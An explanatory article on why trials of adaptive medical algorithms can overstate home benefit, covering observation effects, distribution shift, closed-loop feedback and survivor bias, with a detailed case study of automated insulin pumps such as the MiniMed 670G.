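# Why clinical trials of adaptive algorithms may not predict their behavior in home use

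## What a trial measures and why home use can differ

An adaptive algorithm is a rule that changes its output in response to data from the person or setting it acts on. Many medical devices and health apps now contain one. Regulators approve such devices based largely on clinical trials, in which staff select the participants, train them, send them reminders and follow their progress for weeks or months. People then use the products at home for years, mostly without help. The benefit at home sometimes matches that in the trial, but sometimes falls well short.

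Three things can make an adaptive algorithm behave differently at home than in a trial. First, people may change what they do because researchers are studying, measuring or supporting them (an observation effect). Second, the people, signals or conditions at home may differ from those in the trial (distribution shift). The third cause is specific to adaptive products, which form a closed loop with their users. The algorithm's output changes the body or behavior that supplies its next input, so two groups of users who start out nearly alike can become increasingly different.

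### Randomized trials, efficacy and effectiveness

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign participants to the treatment or to a comparison, such as an older treatment, usual care or an inactive sham device. The groups, called arms, are therefore alike on average in age, severity of illness, motivation and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If outcomes then differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the reason. Analysts usually keep everyone in their assigned arm, even people who stopped using the product (an intention-to-treat analysis), because dropping them would undo the randomization.

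Where they can, researchers also blind participants, clinicians and assessors, so that they don't know who is in which arm. According to *Risk of Bias in Experiments, Quasi-Experiments and Natural Experiments Across Disciplines*, blinding participants lets a trial separate a drug's own effect from a placebo effect, blinding clinicians keeps them from passing their hopes on to patients, and blinding assessors keeps those hopes from affecting the scores. Blinding is hard when users can hear or feel a device working.

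All this secures internal validity, which means good grounds to think that the treatment caused the difference in these people under these conditions. But trials can seldom draw a random sample of patients, as *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* points out, so their samples are not representative. Researchers therefore distinguish efficacy, the benefit under trial or laboratory conditions, from effectiveness, the benefit in ordinary use. *Factors Influencing Community Participation in Internet Interventions Compared With Research Trials* (Batterham, Gulliver and colleagues, 2023) notes that online mental health programs may do worse in practice than in trials because trials have strict entry criteria and research staff support the participants. In its survey of 1,094 Australian adults, chosen to mirror the population by age, gender and location, only about 17% had ever taken part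 in a research trial.

Many trials also measure a surrogate outcome, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, because effects on survival or disability can take years to appear. For example, average blood sugar is used as a surrogate for later damage to the eyes and kidneys. A product can improve the surrogate without improving the real outcome.

### What adapts

Some products follow a fixed feedback rule. An insulin pump of this kind raises or lowers the dose as blood sugar changes, but the formula that turns a reading into a dose doesn't change after approval. Engineers and regulators call such an algorithm locked. A trial of a locked algorithm tests the same rule that people will later use at home.

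Other products learn new rules from their users' data. A phone app, for example, might learn the hours when its owner tends to act on a prompt. A trial of such a product tests the learning method together with the rules it learned from the participants. If participants answer nearly every prompt and customers ignore most of them, the product will learn different rules in home use.

Makers also update a product's software after its trial, so the trial result applies to an older version. The new version may well be better, but the trial did not test it.

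### Distribution shift and the reweighting formula

Suppose a company tests a wristband that guides people with back pain through daily exercises and sets the length of each session based on how many the wearer has missed. In the trial, 80% of users are engaged, meaning they use the wristband about as much as its makers intended. Compared with similar people in the other arm, engaged users gain 12 points on a 100-point scale of daily functioning, and the rest gain 2. The average benefit is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 points.

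So high a share of engaged users is easy to get in a trial. Many trials begin with a run-in period, a stretch before the comparison starts, in which people who cannot or will not follow the protocol often leave. Nobody screens customers in this way, and in this example only 40% of home users are engaged. The simplest forecast of the benefit at home keeps the trial's result for each type of user and changes only the mix:

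home effect = sum over user types of (trial effect for that type × that type's share at home)

That gives 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 points. The average benefit has dropped by 40%, even though the wristband works as well as before for each kind of person.

The formula holds only under conditions, which *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs* describes as two strong assumptions on top of those that the trial itself needs. Every type of user found at home must have taken part in the trial (statisticians call this positivity), and the effect within each type must be the same in both settings (a form of exchangeability). *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* writes the equal-effects condition as

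E(Y¹ − Y⁰ | Z = z, S = 1) = E(Y¹ − Y⁰ | Z = z)

where Y¹ and Y⁰ are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment, Z is the person's type, S = 1 marks people in the study, and E is an average. Among people of type z, in other words, the average effect in the study equals the average effect in the whole target population.

Researchers can often check whether the trial included every type of home user by comparing the traits of the two groups. They cannot check whether the effects are the same in both settings without outcome data from home use. When strict entry rules exclude some home users from a trial, *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* recommends narrowing the target population to avoid extrapolating to people the trial never included.

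A trial can easily miss a whole type of patient. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a cervical screening trial in which family doctors were to offer a home sampling kit or an ordinary smear to women who were behind on screening or had never had it. The women were free to refuse both. Of the 300 who joined, 299 got screened, and all 300 had been screened before. The doctors had apparently picked patients they expected to say yes. Reweighting the results could not show how never-screened women would respond, because the trial included none.

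Types of user should be defined by traits that people have before they receive the product, such as age, severity of pain or a record of keeping appointments. Defining them by engagement is risky because engagement depends partly on the product itself.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a general method for deciding when a result from one population can be applied to another. The method uses a diagram of what causes what, and of where the two populations differ, to determine whether the effect in the new population can be computed and which measurements that would require. They call a positive answer a "license to transport". They complain that researchers ordinarily prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Much of the argument over trials and home use follows this pattern, since everyone agrees that home is different but few people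 write down which differences they are assuming don't matter.

### When being in the trial is part of the treatment

An observation effect violates the condition that the effect within a type is the same in both settings. Suppose trial staff phone the wristband's users every week, and the calls lead engaged users to do their exercises more carefully. Without the calls, those users would gain 9 points instead of 12. The formula still uses the 12 points measured in the trial, so it gives a forecast of 6 points at home, when the true figure is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8. Better data on who buys the wristband would not correct this error.

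Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials*, concluded that when taking part in a trial directly affects the outcome, the average effect among participants is unlikely to carry over to others. Some later work explicitly states the assumption needed, such as *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models*, which lists the absence of Hawthorne effects (observation effects) among the assumptions required to apply results from one population to another.

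That requirement is stricter than necessary. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, proved that the usual calculation still gives the right treatment difference if taking part in the trial shifts the outcome by the same amount in both arms. For example, if friendly phone calls lift everyone's score by 3 points, engaged users with the wristband might improve by 15 and the comparison arm by 3. The difference is 12, and it stays 12 when the calls stop. But the calculation can give the wrong difference when taking part changes the treatment's effect, for example if the calls improve the exercises and the comparison arm has none.

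For products that people operate themselves, the effects of being in a trial usually seem to interact with the treatment. Trial staff do much of their work to keep people using the product, and this help can't affect an arm that has no product to use. Ung and colleagues list regular contact with the research team among the ways trials affect outcomes, but they assume that everyone follows the treatment fully to keep the proof simple. Their result is therefore more reassuring for a pill that a nurse hands to patients than for a wristband that people may stop wearing.

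Berkhout and colleagues came to the subject through a trial that seemed to show an effect shared by both arms. The trial covered 10,597 French patients and found that posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms did not raise uptake of the flu vaccine. Vaccination rose by about 3% in both arms, while coverage in the district fell by 2.4%. Without the comparison arm, the rise would have looked like an effect of the posters. The researchers at first suspected that being in a study had changed behavior. They later judged this effect minimal, because the data came from insurance claims and the doctors had nothing to record. These surgeries differed from others in that their doctors had volunteered for a vaccination study. That is closer to distribution shift, which can produce the same figures as a change in behavior caused by being studied.

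### How strong is the Hawthorne effect?

The Hawthorne effect is named after the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights. Nobody had formally analyzed the records, and most historians thought they had been destroyed. Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and analyzed them in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009). Every lighting change took place on a Monday, and output jumped on those days, but it jumped in the same way on Mondays when nobody changed the lighting. In the second year, the experiments continued in only one room. Output there peaked about 20% above its starting level, but it also rose in the two rooms that had dropped out. Levitt and List call the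 famous pattern "entirely fictional", though they did find weaker signs of an effect. In one of their models, output was 3 to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began.

The original evidence for the Hawthorne effect is weak, but that does not settle whether the effect exists elsewhere. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected 19 studies designed to measure it, nearly all in health research. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence. The pooled odds ratio was 1.17, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.06 to 1.30. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. At 1.17, if 50 in 100 people would do something unobserved, about 54 would do it when they know of the study. In the five randomized trials that could be pooled, the odds ratio was only 1.06, and the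 interval included 1. Results varied so much with the task and setting that the reviewers doubted there was a single effect. A companion article, *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014), proposed its title as a broader term.

The later review by Berkhout and colleagues, of 15 studies in primary care, outpatient clinics and healthy people, found the same pattern with a wider spread. The overall odds ratio was 1.41, but it was 1.79 in the seven weaker studies and 1.04 in the eight better ones, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.09. Some of what is called a Hawthorne effect may also be regression to the mean, because people tend to join a study when their symptoms are unusually bad, and such symptoms tend to return toward normal on their own. In one kidney trial, patients' kidney function improved during a three-month run-in, although the disease usually gets worse.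 Attention, better habits and regression to the mean could each have contributed. The review also found that the effect tends to fade as a study becomes routine and to shrink or vanish once observation ends.

These figures mostly describe what happens when people fill in a questionnaire or know that someone is watching, because McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne left out studies that combined observation with anything else, such as feedback on performance. A device trial may add training, a helpline, reminders and regular visits. There is little reason to expect their combined effect to be as small as the effect of a questionnaire.

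Recent experiments with activity trackers fit this reading. König, Pasko and colleagues (2024), in *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity*, recruited 252 American adults who already owned a step counter and compared their steps in the two weeks before and after joining. Joining made no difference on average. In two experiments, Häusser, Janurek and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep*, gave people a red motion sensor for one week and a black one for another, telling them that the red one recorded exercise and the black one recorded sleep. Each sensor actually recorded both. People moved no more when they believed the sensor was tracking exercise, and slept no differently when they believed it was tracking sleep. An earlier meta-analysis had found a small average effect on activity, about a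 quarter of a standard deviation, but Häusser and colleagues attribute much of it to two pedometer studies. Passive measurement by a small sensor therefore seems to change behavior very little, at least among students and people who already count their steps.

Video cameras may change people's behavior somewhat more. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* and found that 15% of participants said they had changed their behavior because of the camera. Results varied widely between the studies, and most relied on self-report. Momentary surveys, which send short questions to a person's phone several times a day to record experience as it happens, are even less passive. König and colleagues suspect that asking people about exercise every few hours also reminds them to exercise.

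### Believing that an algorithm is helping

With adaptive products, the belief that a system adjusts to its user can also raise expectations by itself. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles online. In one condition, they told participants that an AI was reading stress from the webcam picture and choosing puzzles of suitable difficulty. There was no AI, and the difficulty never adapted. In the second of two experiments, with 75 people in the analysis, participants expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles (61%) with the supposed AI and 21.1 (53%) without it. They actually solved 61.2% and 60.8%. Afterwards, they still rated their performance with the supposed AI more highly.

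Warnings do little to lower such hopes. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told half of their 64 participants that a sham AI had worsened performance and raised stress in earlier users. On average, both groups still expected to do better with it. They also did slightly better at the task, which was to identify letters that flashed on a screen. With the sham AI, they answered in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and got 90.1% correct instead of 89.4%. Differences that small would rarely matter in medicine. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 participants use the same computer mouse three times, twice with an invented story about AI support. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but speed, errors and ratings of workload and usability showed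 no reliable change.

So the belief reliably changes what people expect, sometimes changes how they rate the result, and barely changes what they do. That matters most for trials that cannot be blinded and that rely on self-reported outcomes such as pain, mood or satisfaction. The belief distorts how much of the result is credited to the algorithm, but it need not make results at home differ from those in the trial. Unlike the presence of research staff, it can continue at home, where marketing can reinforce it.

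### The closed loop

A locked algorithm can treat two groups of people by exactly the same rule and still leave them in very different places. Two lines describe the arrangement:

next state = f(state, action, disturbance)

action = rule(measurement)

The state is whatever the product is trying to influence, and f is how the body or the person responds. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as a cold or a holiday. The rule turns a measurement of the state into an action, the action helps determine the next state, and the cycle repeats.

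For the wristband, let the state be the shortfall in engagement, measured in percentage points below the usual level. The rule lengthens sessions in proportion to the shortfall, to make up for missed exercise. In the trial, staff encourage people to do the extra minutes, which helps them get back into the habit, and the shortfall halves each week. A dip of 1.6 points after a holiday becomes 0.8, then 0.4, and is soon negligible. At home, nobody encourages them, and the longer sessions put them off. Suppose the shortfall there grows by a fifth each week. The same dip of 1.6 points becomes 1.9, then 2.3, and reaches 9.9 after ten weeks.

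The rule was the same in the trial and at home, but the outcomes differed because the loop multiplied a deviation by 0.5 on each turn in the trial and by 1.2 at home. A deviation dies away if the multiplier is between −1 and 1 and grows if it is above 1. Below −1, the product overcorrects in swings that get wider each time. The multiplier depends on both the rule and the user's response, so testing the rule on one group of people does not establish the multiplier for another. Even under home conditions, a short trial could easily miss the shortfall, which would be only 2.8 points after three weeks.

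A loop that corrects deviations keeps the sensor's reading on target, so if the sensor always reads too high, the loop will keep the true state too low by about the same amount. In a trial, a technician may notice a loose sensor strap that a home user might miss.

Engagement at home has now fallen from about 40% to about 30%, which lowers the average benefit from 4.8 points to 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1. Reweighting by customers' traits on the day of purchase would not have predicted this, because the wristband itself changed the share of engaged users. A loop can also help the user. If people at home had responded to longer sessions as they did in the trial, the dip would have disappeared and the average would have stayed at 4.8.

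The company might not notice the decline. If it calculates the benefit only from people who still use the wristband as intended, it will find a steady 9 points, close to the 10 measured in the trial. This is survivor bias, judging a product by data from those who kept using it, and it leaves out the 70% of customers who gain only 2 points.

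## Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body take sugar (glucose) out of the blood. People with the disease must take insulin by injection or through a pump. They need a slow, continuous supply, called basal insulin, and an extra dose, called a bolus, to cover each meal. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the eyes and kidneys over the years and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much insulin can lower glucose so far that the person has a seizure or passes out.

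Pumps that set part of the dose automatically reached the market about a decade ago. Researchers have since published trials, clinic records and data from hundreds of thousands of home users. Most of them report time in range, which is the percentage of time that a person's glucose, measured by a sensor worn under the skin, stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). The usual goal is more than 70%. Five percentage points equal 1.2 hours a day. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence linking each 5-point rise to a 28% lower risk of damage to the retina.

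Time in range is a surrogate outcome, and it can't be measured once someone takes off the sensor. HbA1c, an older measure, comes from a blood test and reflects glucose over about three months whether or not the person wears a sensor. A common goal is below 7%. The two measures give different impressions of how one of these pumps performed at home.

### How the MiniMed 670G worked

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the MiniMed 670G, made by Medtronic, in September 2016. It was the first commercial pump that could both raise and lower basal insulin by itself. Its makers called it a hybrid closed loop, because the user still had to handle meals. The FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*, describes a cycle that repeated every five minutes in automatic mode:

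1. The sensor measured glucose in the fluid under the skin and sent the reading to the pump by radio.
2. The pump compared the reading with a target, normally 120 mg/dL, or 150 during exercise.
3. The algorithm raised, lowered or stopped the flow of basal insulin.
4. The insulin changed the user's glucose, and with it the readings that followed.

Jendle, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, identify the rule in the third step as a proportional-integral-derivative controller with insulin feedback. Medtronic keeps the details to itself, but controllers of this type have the general form

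basal rate = a × (gap now) + b × (gap added up over time) + c × (speed of change) − d × (insulin still active)

where the gap is the sensor reading minus the target, and a, b, c and d are constants. The first term responds to high glucose and the second to glucose that stays high. The third responds to a rise before it has gone far. The last term holds back insulin when earlier doses have yet to take full effect, since insulin under the skin works slowly and a controller without this brake would tend to overshoot.

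The algorithm was locked and applied the same rule to everyone, although it used each person's recent insulin needs as an input and new users had to run the pump manually for 48 hours before switching it to automatic.

According to Medtronic's *About Auto Mode*, users still had to enter the carbohydrates in each meal so that the pump could calculate a bolus. They also had to calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick blood test at least every 12 hours, and Medtronic recommended three or four times a day. If a finger-prick reading was above 150, the pump might recommend a correction bolus, which the user had to approve.

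The pump switched to a steady, safe basal rate if it had received no sensor reading for more than five minutes, if the sensor and the finger-prick test disagreed, or if it had been giving an unusually large or small amount of insulin. It then prompted the user to fix the problem. If the problem wasn't fixed within 90 minutes, the pump left automatic mode and ran on whatever rates the user and doctor had programmed earlier.

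### The pivotal trials

*Glucose outcomes with the in-home use of a hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* (Garg, Weinzimer and colleagues, 2017) reported the trial that led to the system's approval. The trial included 94 adults and 30 adolescents (aged 14 to 21). After a two-week run-in with the pump in manual mode, they used automatic mode for three months, including six days and five nights in a hotel under supervision. The median adult spent 88.0% of the time in automatic mode and the median adolescent 75.8%. Time in range rose from 68.8% to 73.8% in adults and from 60.4% to 67.2% in adolescents. Afterwards, 99 of the 124 participants chose to keep the system, according to the conference poster *Pivotal trial of a hybrid closed-loop system in type 1 diabetes (T1D)* (2016).

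A second trial tested the pump in 105 children. Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children 7–13 Years*, found median use of 80.6% and a rise in time in range from 56.2% to 65.0%. No child left during the three months of automatic mode, and 102 kept the system afterwards. The families had a lot of support and instructions. Staff trained children and parents, and told them to test blood four to six times a day and upload the pump's data every two weeks. An adult had to be with the child every night. Besides the run-in visits, the trial included three office visits, three phone visits and a hotel stay with at least four hours of exercise a day.

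Neither trial had a control group. Both compared participants with their own results from the run-in, so they could not separate the effect of the automation from that of the training and attention. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* (Nallicheri, Mahoney and colleagues, 2022) lists two later randomized trials of other pumps in which the comparison arm used a sensor and a pump without automatic dosing. Time in range in that arm stayed at 59% in the trial of adolescents and adults and rose from 51% to 55% in the trial of children. As a rough estimate, if the children in the 670G trial responded to being in a study in the same way, about 4 of their 8.8 points were not due to automatic mode.

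There is better evidence that the 670G itself helped. Vijayanand and colleagues cite a six-month randomized trial in 135 Australian adolescents that found time in range was 6.7 percentage points higher with the pump than with conventional treatment. So the pump worked for people who used it, but it was unclear how many would keep using it.

### What clinics saw

Lal, Basina and colleagues at Stanford University followed patients aged 9 to 61 who started the 670G as part of their ordinary care, in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019). Of the 84 who enrolled, 5 never came back and 79 provided data. At one week, 67 of the 68 people with data had managed to get started. But 22 of the 79 had stopped using automatic mode by three months, 27 by six months and 26 (33%) by twelve. Of those 26, 16 blamed problems with the sensor. Others had trouble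 getting supplies, feared low glucose, preferred injections or found that the pump got in the way of sports.

The 33% depends on the denominator. Lal and colleagues divided the 26 people who had quit automatic mode by all 79 who ever provided data, which counts anyone who missed the twelve-month visit as still using it. Dividing by only the people seen at that visit would give a higher share, such as 43% if 60 people had come in. The true share probably lies between the two figures, because the first is too low if some of the missing people had quit and the second is too high if most of them were still using automatic mode.

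*Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 children and young adults, with an average age of about 16, at the Barbara Davis Center in Colorado. Their average use of automatic mode fell from 65.5% of the time in the first month to 51.2% in the sixth, and 30% had stopped using it by then. Use fell even though the patients had practiced in manual mode for one to two weeks, then had training in automatic mode and a follow-up call, according to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019). Of the 28 who quit, 10 did so in the first three months and 18 in the next three. Twenty-one of them also stopped using the glucose sensor.

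Results from a year-long follow-up at the same center looked worse. Berget, in *HCL Use Decreases Significantly Across Time in Youth with T1D*, reported that 46 of 93 young people had stopped using the system within twelve months. Average use had fallen to 47%, and time in range had dropped from 61% in the first month to 54%.

Results were milder at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, where 10 of 71 children stopped using the system, 6 of them within six months. Vijayanand and colleagues analyzed glucose data from 52 of the 71, excluding six who had already used such a system in research and those without sensor data from before the start or at three months. Among these 52, time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 69% at three months and 63% at six months. In Boston, nearly a fifth of first-time users quit, according to the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin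 pump proves hard to use* (2019).

Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain these results. Doctors from Stanford and the Barbara Davis Center co-wrote the paper on the children's trial, so some of the same specialists worked in both settings.

### Why use fell

Distribution shift explains part of the gap. Three quarters of the people in the first pivotal trial were adults, who tend to use automatic mode more. In a study of 276 American users described by the limbic, a medical news site, people aged 26 to 49 spent 79% of the time in automatic mode and those over 60 spent 85%, and neither figure fell over a year. Users under 26 spent 71%, and their figure fell. Reweighting the trial's results by age would have lowered the forecast for a children's clinic from about 87%, the median for everyone in the trial, to about 76%, the median for adolescents. But Colorado's average was only 65.5% in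 the first month and 51.2% in the sixth, so age explains about half of the difference at first and only about a third by the sixth month.

The Colorado patients also had less well-controlled diabetes. Their average HbA1c was 8.8% at the start, against 7.7% for the adolescents in the trial. Perth is useful here because its patients resembled the trial's more closely, with an HbA1c of 7.6% and a time in range of about 60%. At four weeks, they also used automatic mode about as much as the trial participants did. The decline came later, which suggests that something other than the mix of patients wore down their use. (The comparison is a little unfair to the clinics, which reported averages, while the trials reported medians. A few people who hardly use a pump pull down an average much more than a median.)

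One possible explanation is that the pivotal trials lasted three months, and most of those who quit in Colorado did so after that. The trial also showed a hint of this problem, as use among 31 of its adolescents and young adults fell from 87% to 72% by the end.

Differences in support may also explain why automatic mode is used more in trials than at home. Forlenza and colleagues noticed that the children in their trial used it more than the adolescents in the earlier one. They thought the most likely reason was that the protocol required parents to be involved, along with the supervision that young children get anyway. This would be an observation effect in the broad sense used here, and it is plausible because a parent who has promised to help will notice a missed calibration. In Perth, families had regular reviews for the first four weeks, and use was close to the trial's level at that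 point. But no one randomly assigned families to more or less support, so its effect remains an inference.

The closed loop may have made small lapses worse. Suppose a teenager forgets to enter the carbohydrates at lunch. The pump gives no meal bolus, and glucose climbs faster than basal insulin can bring it down. After a period of high readings, the pump leaves automatic mode, sounds an alarm and requires a finger-prick test before it will restart. In the children's trial, even with close supervision, pumps left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times a week per participant, mostly because of prolonged high glucose, failed sensor checks or missed calibrations. At home, with less help, there would be more lapses and alarms, giving users more reason to stop wearing the system.

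Families' answers to a questionnaire from Vijayanand and colleagues fit this account. Of the 38 families that responded, 12 listed frequent exits from automatic mode among the features they liked least, and 10 listed alarms that disturbed sleep. Those who had given up mentioned alarms, lost sleep, the workload and the effect on daily life. Still, none of these studies tracked individual users from missed bolus to alarm to quitting, so the size of this effect is unknown.

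Whether the benefit shrank along with use depends on the measure. In Colorado, time in range rose from 50.7% to 56.9% over six months, a gain of 6.2 points, which is almost the same as the 6.8 points that adolescents gained in the trial. HbA1c, however, fell by 0.3 points in Colorado and by 0.6 in the trial's adolescents. In Perth, HbA1c fell from 7.6% to 7.2% at three months and was back at 7.6% at six, although only 37 children had a test by then because the pandemic had moved many visits online.

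Missing sensor data probably explains some of this. Three quarters of those who quit in Colorado stopped wearing the sensor, so they contributed little or nothing to the later figures for time in range, but their HbA1c could still be measured with a blood test at the clinic. HbA1c is therefore the better guide to what happened to everyone who started, and it suggests that about half of the trial's benefit for adolescents persisted in Colorado.

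### A randomized trial nine years after approval

In December 2025, Jendle and colleagues published a six-month randomized trial comparing the same algorithm, in the 670G or its successor, the 770G, with multiple daily injections. The trial took place at 32 centers in North America, Europe and New Zealand. Pump users with an HbA1c above 8% spent 77.6% of the time in automatic mode, and their HbA1c fell by 0.7 points more than with injections. Those at or below 8% spent 85.3% of the time in automatic mode, and the pump cut their time below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points relative to injections.

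Even people with poorly controlled diabetes can use this system most of the time for six months. Their starting HbA1c was 9.1%, slightly worse than in Colorado. Something about this trial kept use high, and one obvious candidate is its two-week run-in, when participants had to show that they could wear a sensor properly and do the daily blood tests. Of the 276 people enrolled, 12 withdrew during the run-in and 252 went on to randomization. Eight of the 12 cited burden or lack of time, as one would expect of people who would later have stopped using the system.

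The dropouts are too few to explain much, though. Of the 129 people assigned to the pump, 12 later withdrew, or 9%. If the 12 people who left during the run-in had stayed, and six of them had been assigned to the pump and then quit, the share would rise to 18 of 135, or 13%. That is still far below the share in Stanford and Colorado, where about a third gave up automatic mode within six months. The published figures for use may also cover only the 117 people who finished. If so, counting the 12 who withdrew after being assigned to the pump as zero would lower average use to about 74%.

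Selection before enrollment was probably more important. People who volunteer for a six-month study with frequent visits are not a random sample of those whose doctor suggests a pump. Age matters too, since participants on the pump averaged 29 years old in the first group and 37 in the second, about twice the age of the patients in Colorado.

Unlike the first pivotal trials, this one had a comparison arm that could show how much people improved without the pump. Among people who started above 8%, HbA1c in the injection arm fell from 8.9% to 8.2% with no new device, likely because of regression to the mean and closer attention. Without a control group, the whole drop of 1.4 points in the pump arm would have been attributed to the pump, about twice its actual effect. In the better-controlled group, HbA1c in the injection arm barely changed, so this problem mainly affects trials that recruit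 people with poorly controlled diabetes.

### Later pumps seem to match their trials

Later pumps do not appear to have followed the same course as the 670G, so its story may not be a simple warning about trials. The three most important here are Tandem's Control-IQ, released in the United States in 2020; Medtronic's own MiniMed 780G, released in Europe the same year; and Insulet's Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump that sticks to the skin, released in 2022. All three set basal insulin automatically but still need the user to announce meals.

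Control-IQ's trial and home results match most closely. In its main randomized trial, time in range rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison arm did not change. Nallicheri and colleagues compared this with a year of data from 9,451 home users, whose time in range also rose ten points, from 63.6% to 73.6%. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomized trials and found a similar advantage of 11.75 points.

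*Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) analyzed data that 4,120 people in nine countries had uploaded to Medtronic's servers. Their average time in range was 76.2%, slightly better than the 74.5% in the pivotal trial, and they spent 94.1% of the time in automatic mode. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* cites later, larger datasets, with a time in range of 72.3% for over 100,000 users of the 780G and 71.5% for over 20,000 users of Control-IQ, and calls the similarity to the pivotal studies reassuring. A 2024 review included 20 home studies with 171,209 people.

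*A systematic literature review and meta-analysis of real-world evidence* (Pöhlmann, Smith-Palmer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest synthesis so far, with 34 studies and 635,463 users. It estimated 73.9% for the 780G, again close to the trial, but only 60.1% for Omnipod 5 (confidence interval 54.0% to 65.9%). The Omnipod 5 estimate is below every one of the system's main trial results, including the 68.1% that *Closed-loop therapy* lists for children aged 2 to 5.

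The uploaded data can be checked against clinic data. *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ* (Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues, 2026) compared the three systems in 213 adults at a group of London hospitals. The table shows its results alongside the others.

| System | Main trial | Large home datasets | London clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | 68.8 → 73.8 (adults); 60.4 → 67.2 (adolescents) | 66.0 → 73.3 | not included |
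| Control-IQ | 61 → 71 | 63.6 → 73.6 | 59.3 → 67.0 |
| MiniMed 780G | 68.8 → 74.5 | 63.4 → 75.5 | 52.0 → 73.4 |
| Omnipod 5 | 64.7 → 73.9 (age 14 and over); 52.5 → 68.0 (age 6 to 13) | 60.1 afterwards | 51.9 → 67.5 |

*Average time in range in percent, before and after starting the system. The trial figures and the home data for the 670G and Control-IQ are those listed by Nallicheri and colleagues. The home data for the 780G are from the 812 people in Da Silva and colleagues' study who had also uploaded data from before the switch, and those for Omnipod 5 are from Pöhlmann and colleagues.*

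The London patients ended up 1 to 6 points below the trial participants on each system. They had also started lower, and with the 780G and Omnipod 5 they gained much more than the trial participants had. Someone at 52% has more room to improve than someone at 69%, so neither the gain nor the final level fairly tests how well a trial predicts home results unless the starting points are similar. They were close only for Control-IQ, where the London patients gained 7.7 points compared with 10 in the trial, a real but modest shortfall. Khan and colleagues warn against ranking the three systems on these figures because each group wore different sensors.

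### Who is missing from the uploads

In uploaded data from 3,141 people, shown in the first row of the table, the 670G appears to perform as well as in its trial, with a gain of 7.3 points. A later dataset of 14,899 users, cited by Da Silva and colleagues, shows a time in range of 72.0%. Yet a third of Stanford's patients and half of Colorado's young patients gave up this pump within a year. Good results in uploaded data for the 780G or Control-IQ therefore do not by themselves show that people kept using them.

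Data uploaded from home use are subject to survivor bias, because pumps that are no longer in use upload nothing. If a third of users stop and go back to their old time in range, a gain of 7.3 percentage points among the rest becomes an average of 4.9 across everyone who started. If half stop, the average is 3.7. The uploads would overstate the average benefit by half in the first case and by a factor of two in the second, although each reading is correct.

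Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out some users. Of the 6,710 people in the nine countries who had uploaded data, 5,327 agreed to let Medtronic use it, and 4,120 of those had at least ten days of sensor readings after switching on automatic mode. Personal details had been removed to comply with privacy rules, so the team could not tell how many people had quit, or why. Six of the paper's eight authors worked for Medtronic.

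If the 2,590 excluded people had not benefited from the pump and had stayed at 63.4%, the starting level of the users with earlier data, the average for all 6,710 would be about 71% instead of 76.2%. That would still be a clear improvement on 63.4%. The assumption is probably too pessimistic, since some people surely declined to share their data for reasons unrelated to their glucose, and others may have started just before the study closed. But the calculation leaves out people who never uploaded any data, and no one knows how many there were.

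The short follow-up is a more serious weakness. The average user in this dataset had been on the system for 54 days. In Colorado, most of the people who would eventually abandon the 670G were still using it at that point. The year of Control-IQ data better shows whether the benefit lasts, but it can only track glucose for the full year in people who kept uploading.

Larger samples do not fix this. Pöhlmann and colleagues included only studies with at least 250 users and at least ten days of sensor data, and they still urge caution because of biases in such evidence. Clinic studies can have the same problem. Khan and colleagues used data from the latest four weeks in which a patient had worn the sensor more than 70% of the time, at least three months after starting. The typical patient who quit in Colorado had also stopped using the sensor and so could not have met that condition.

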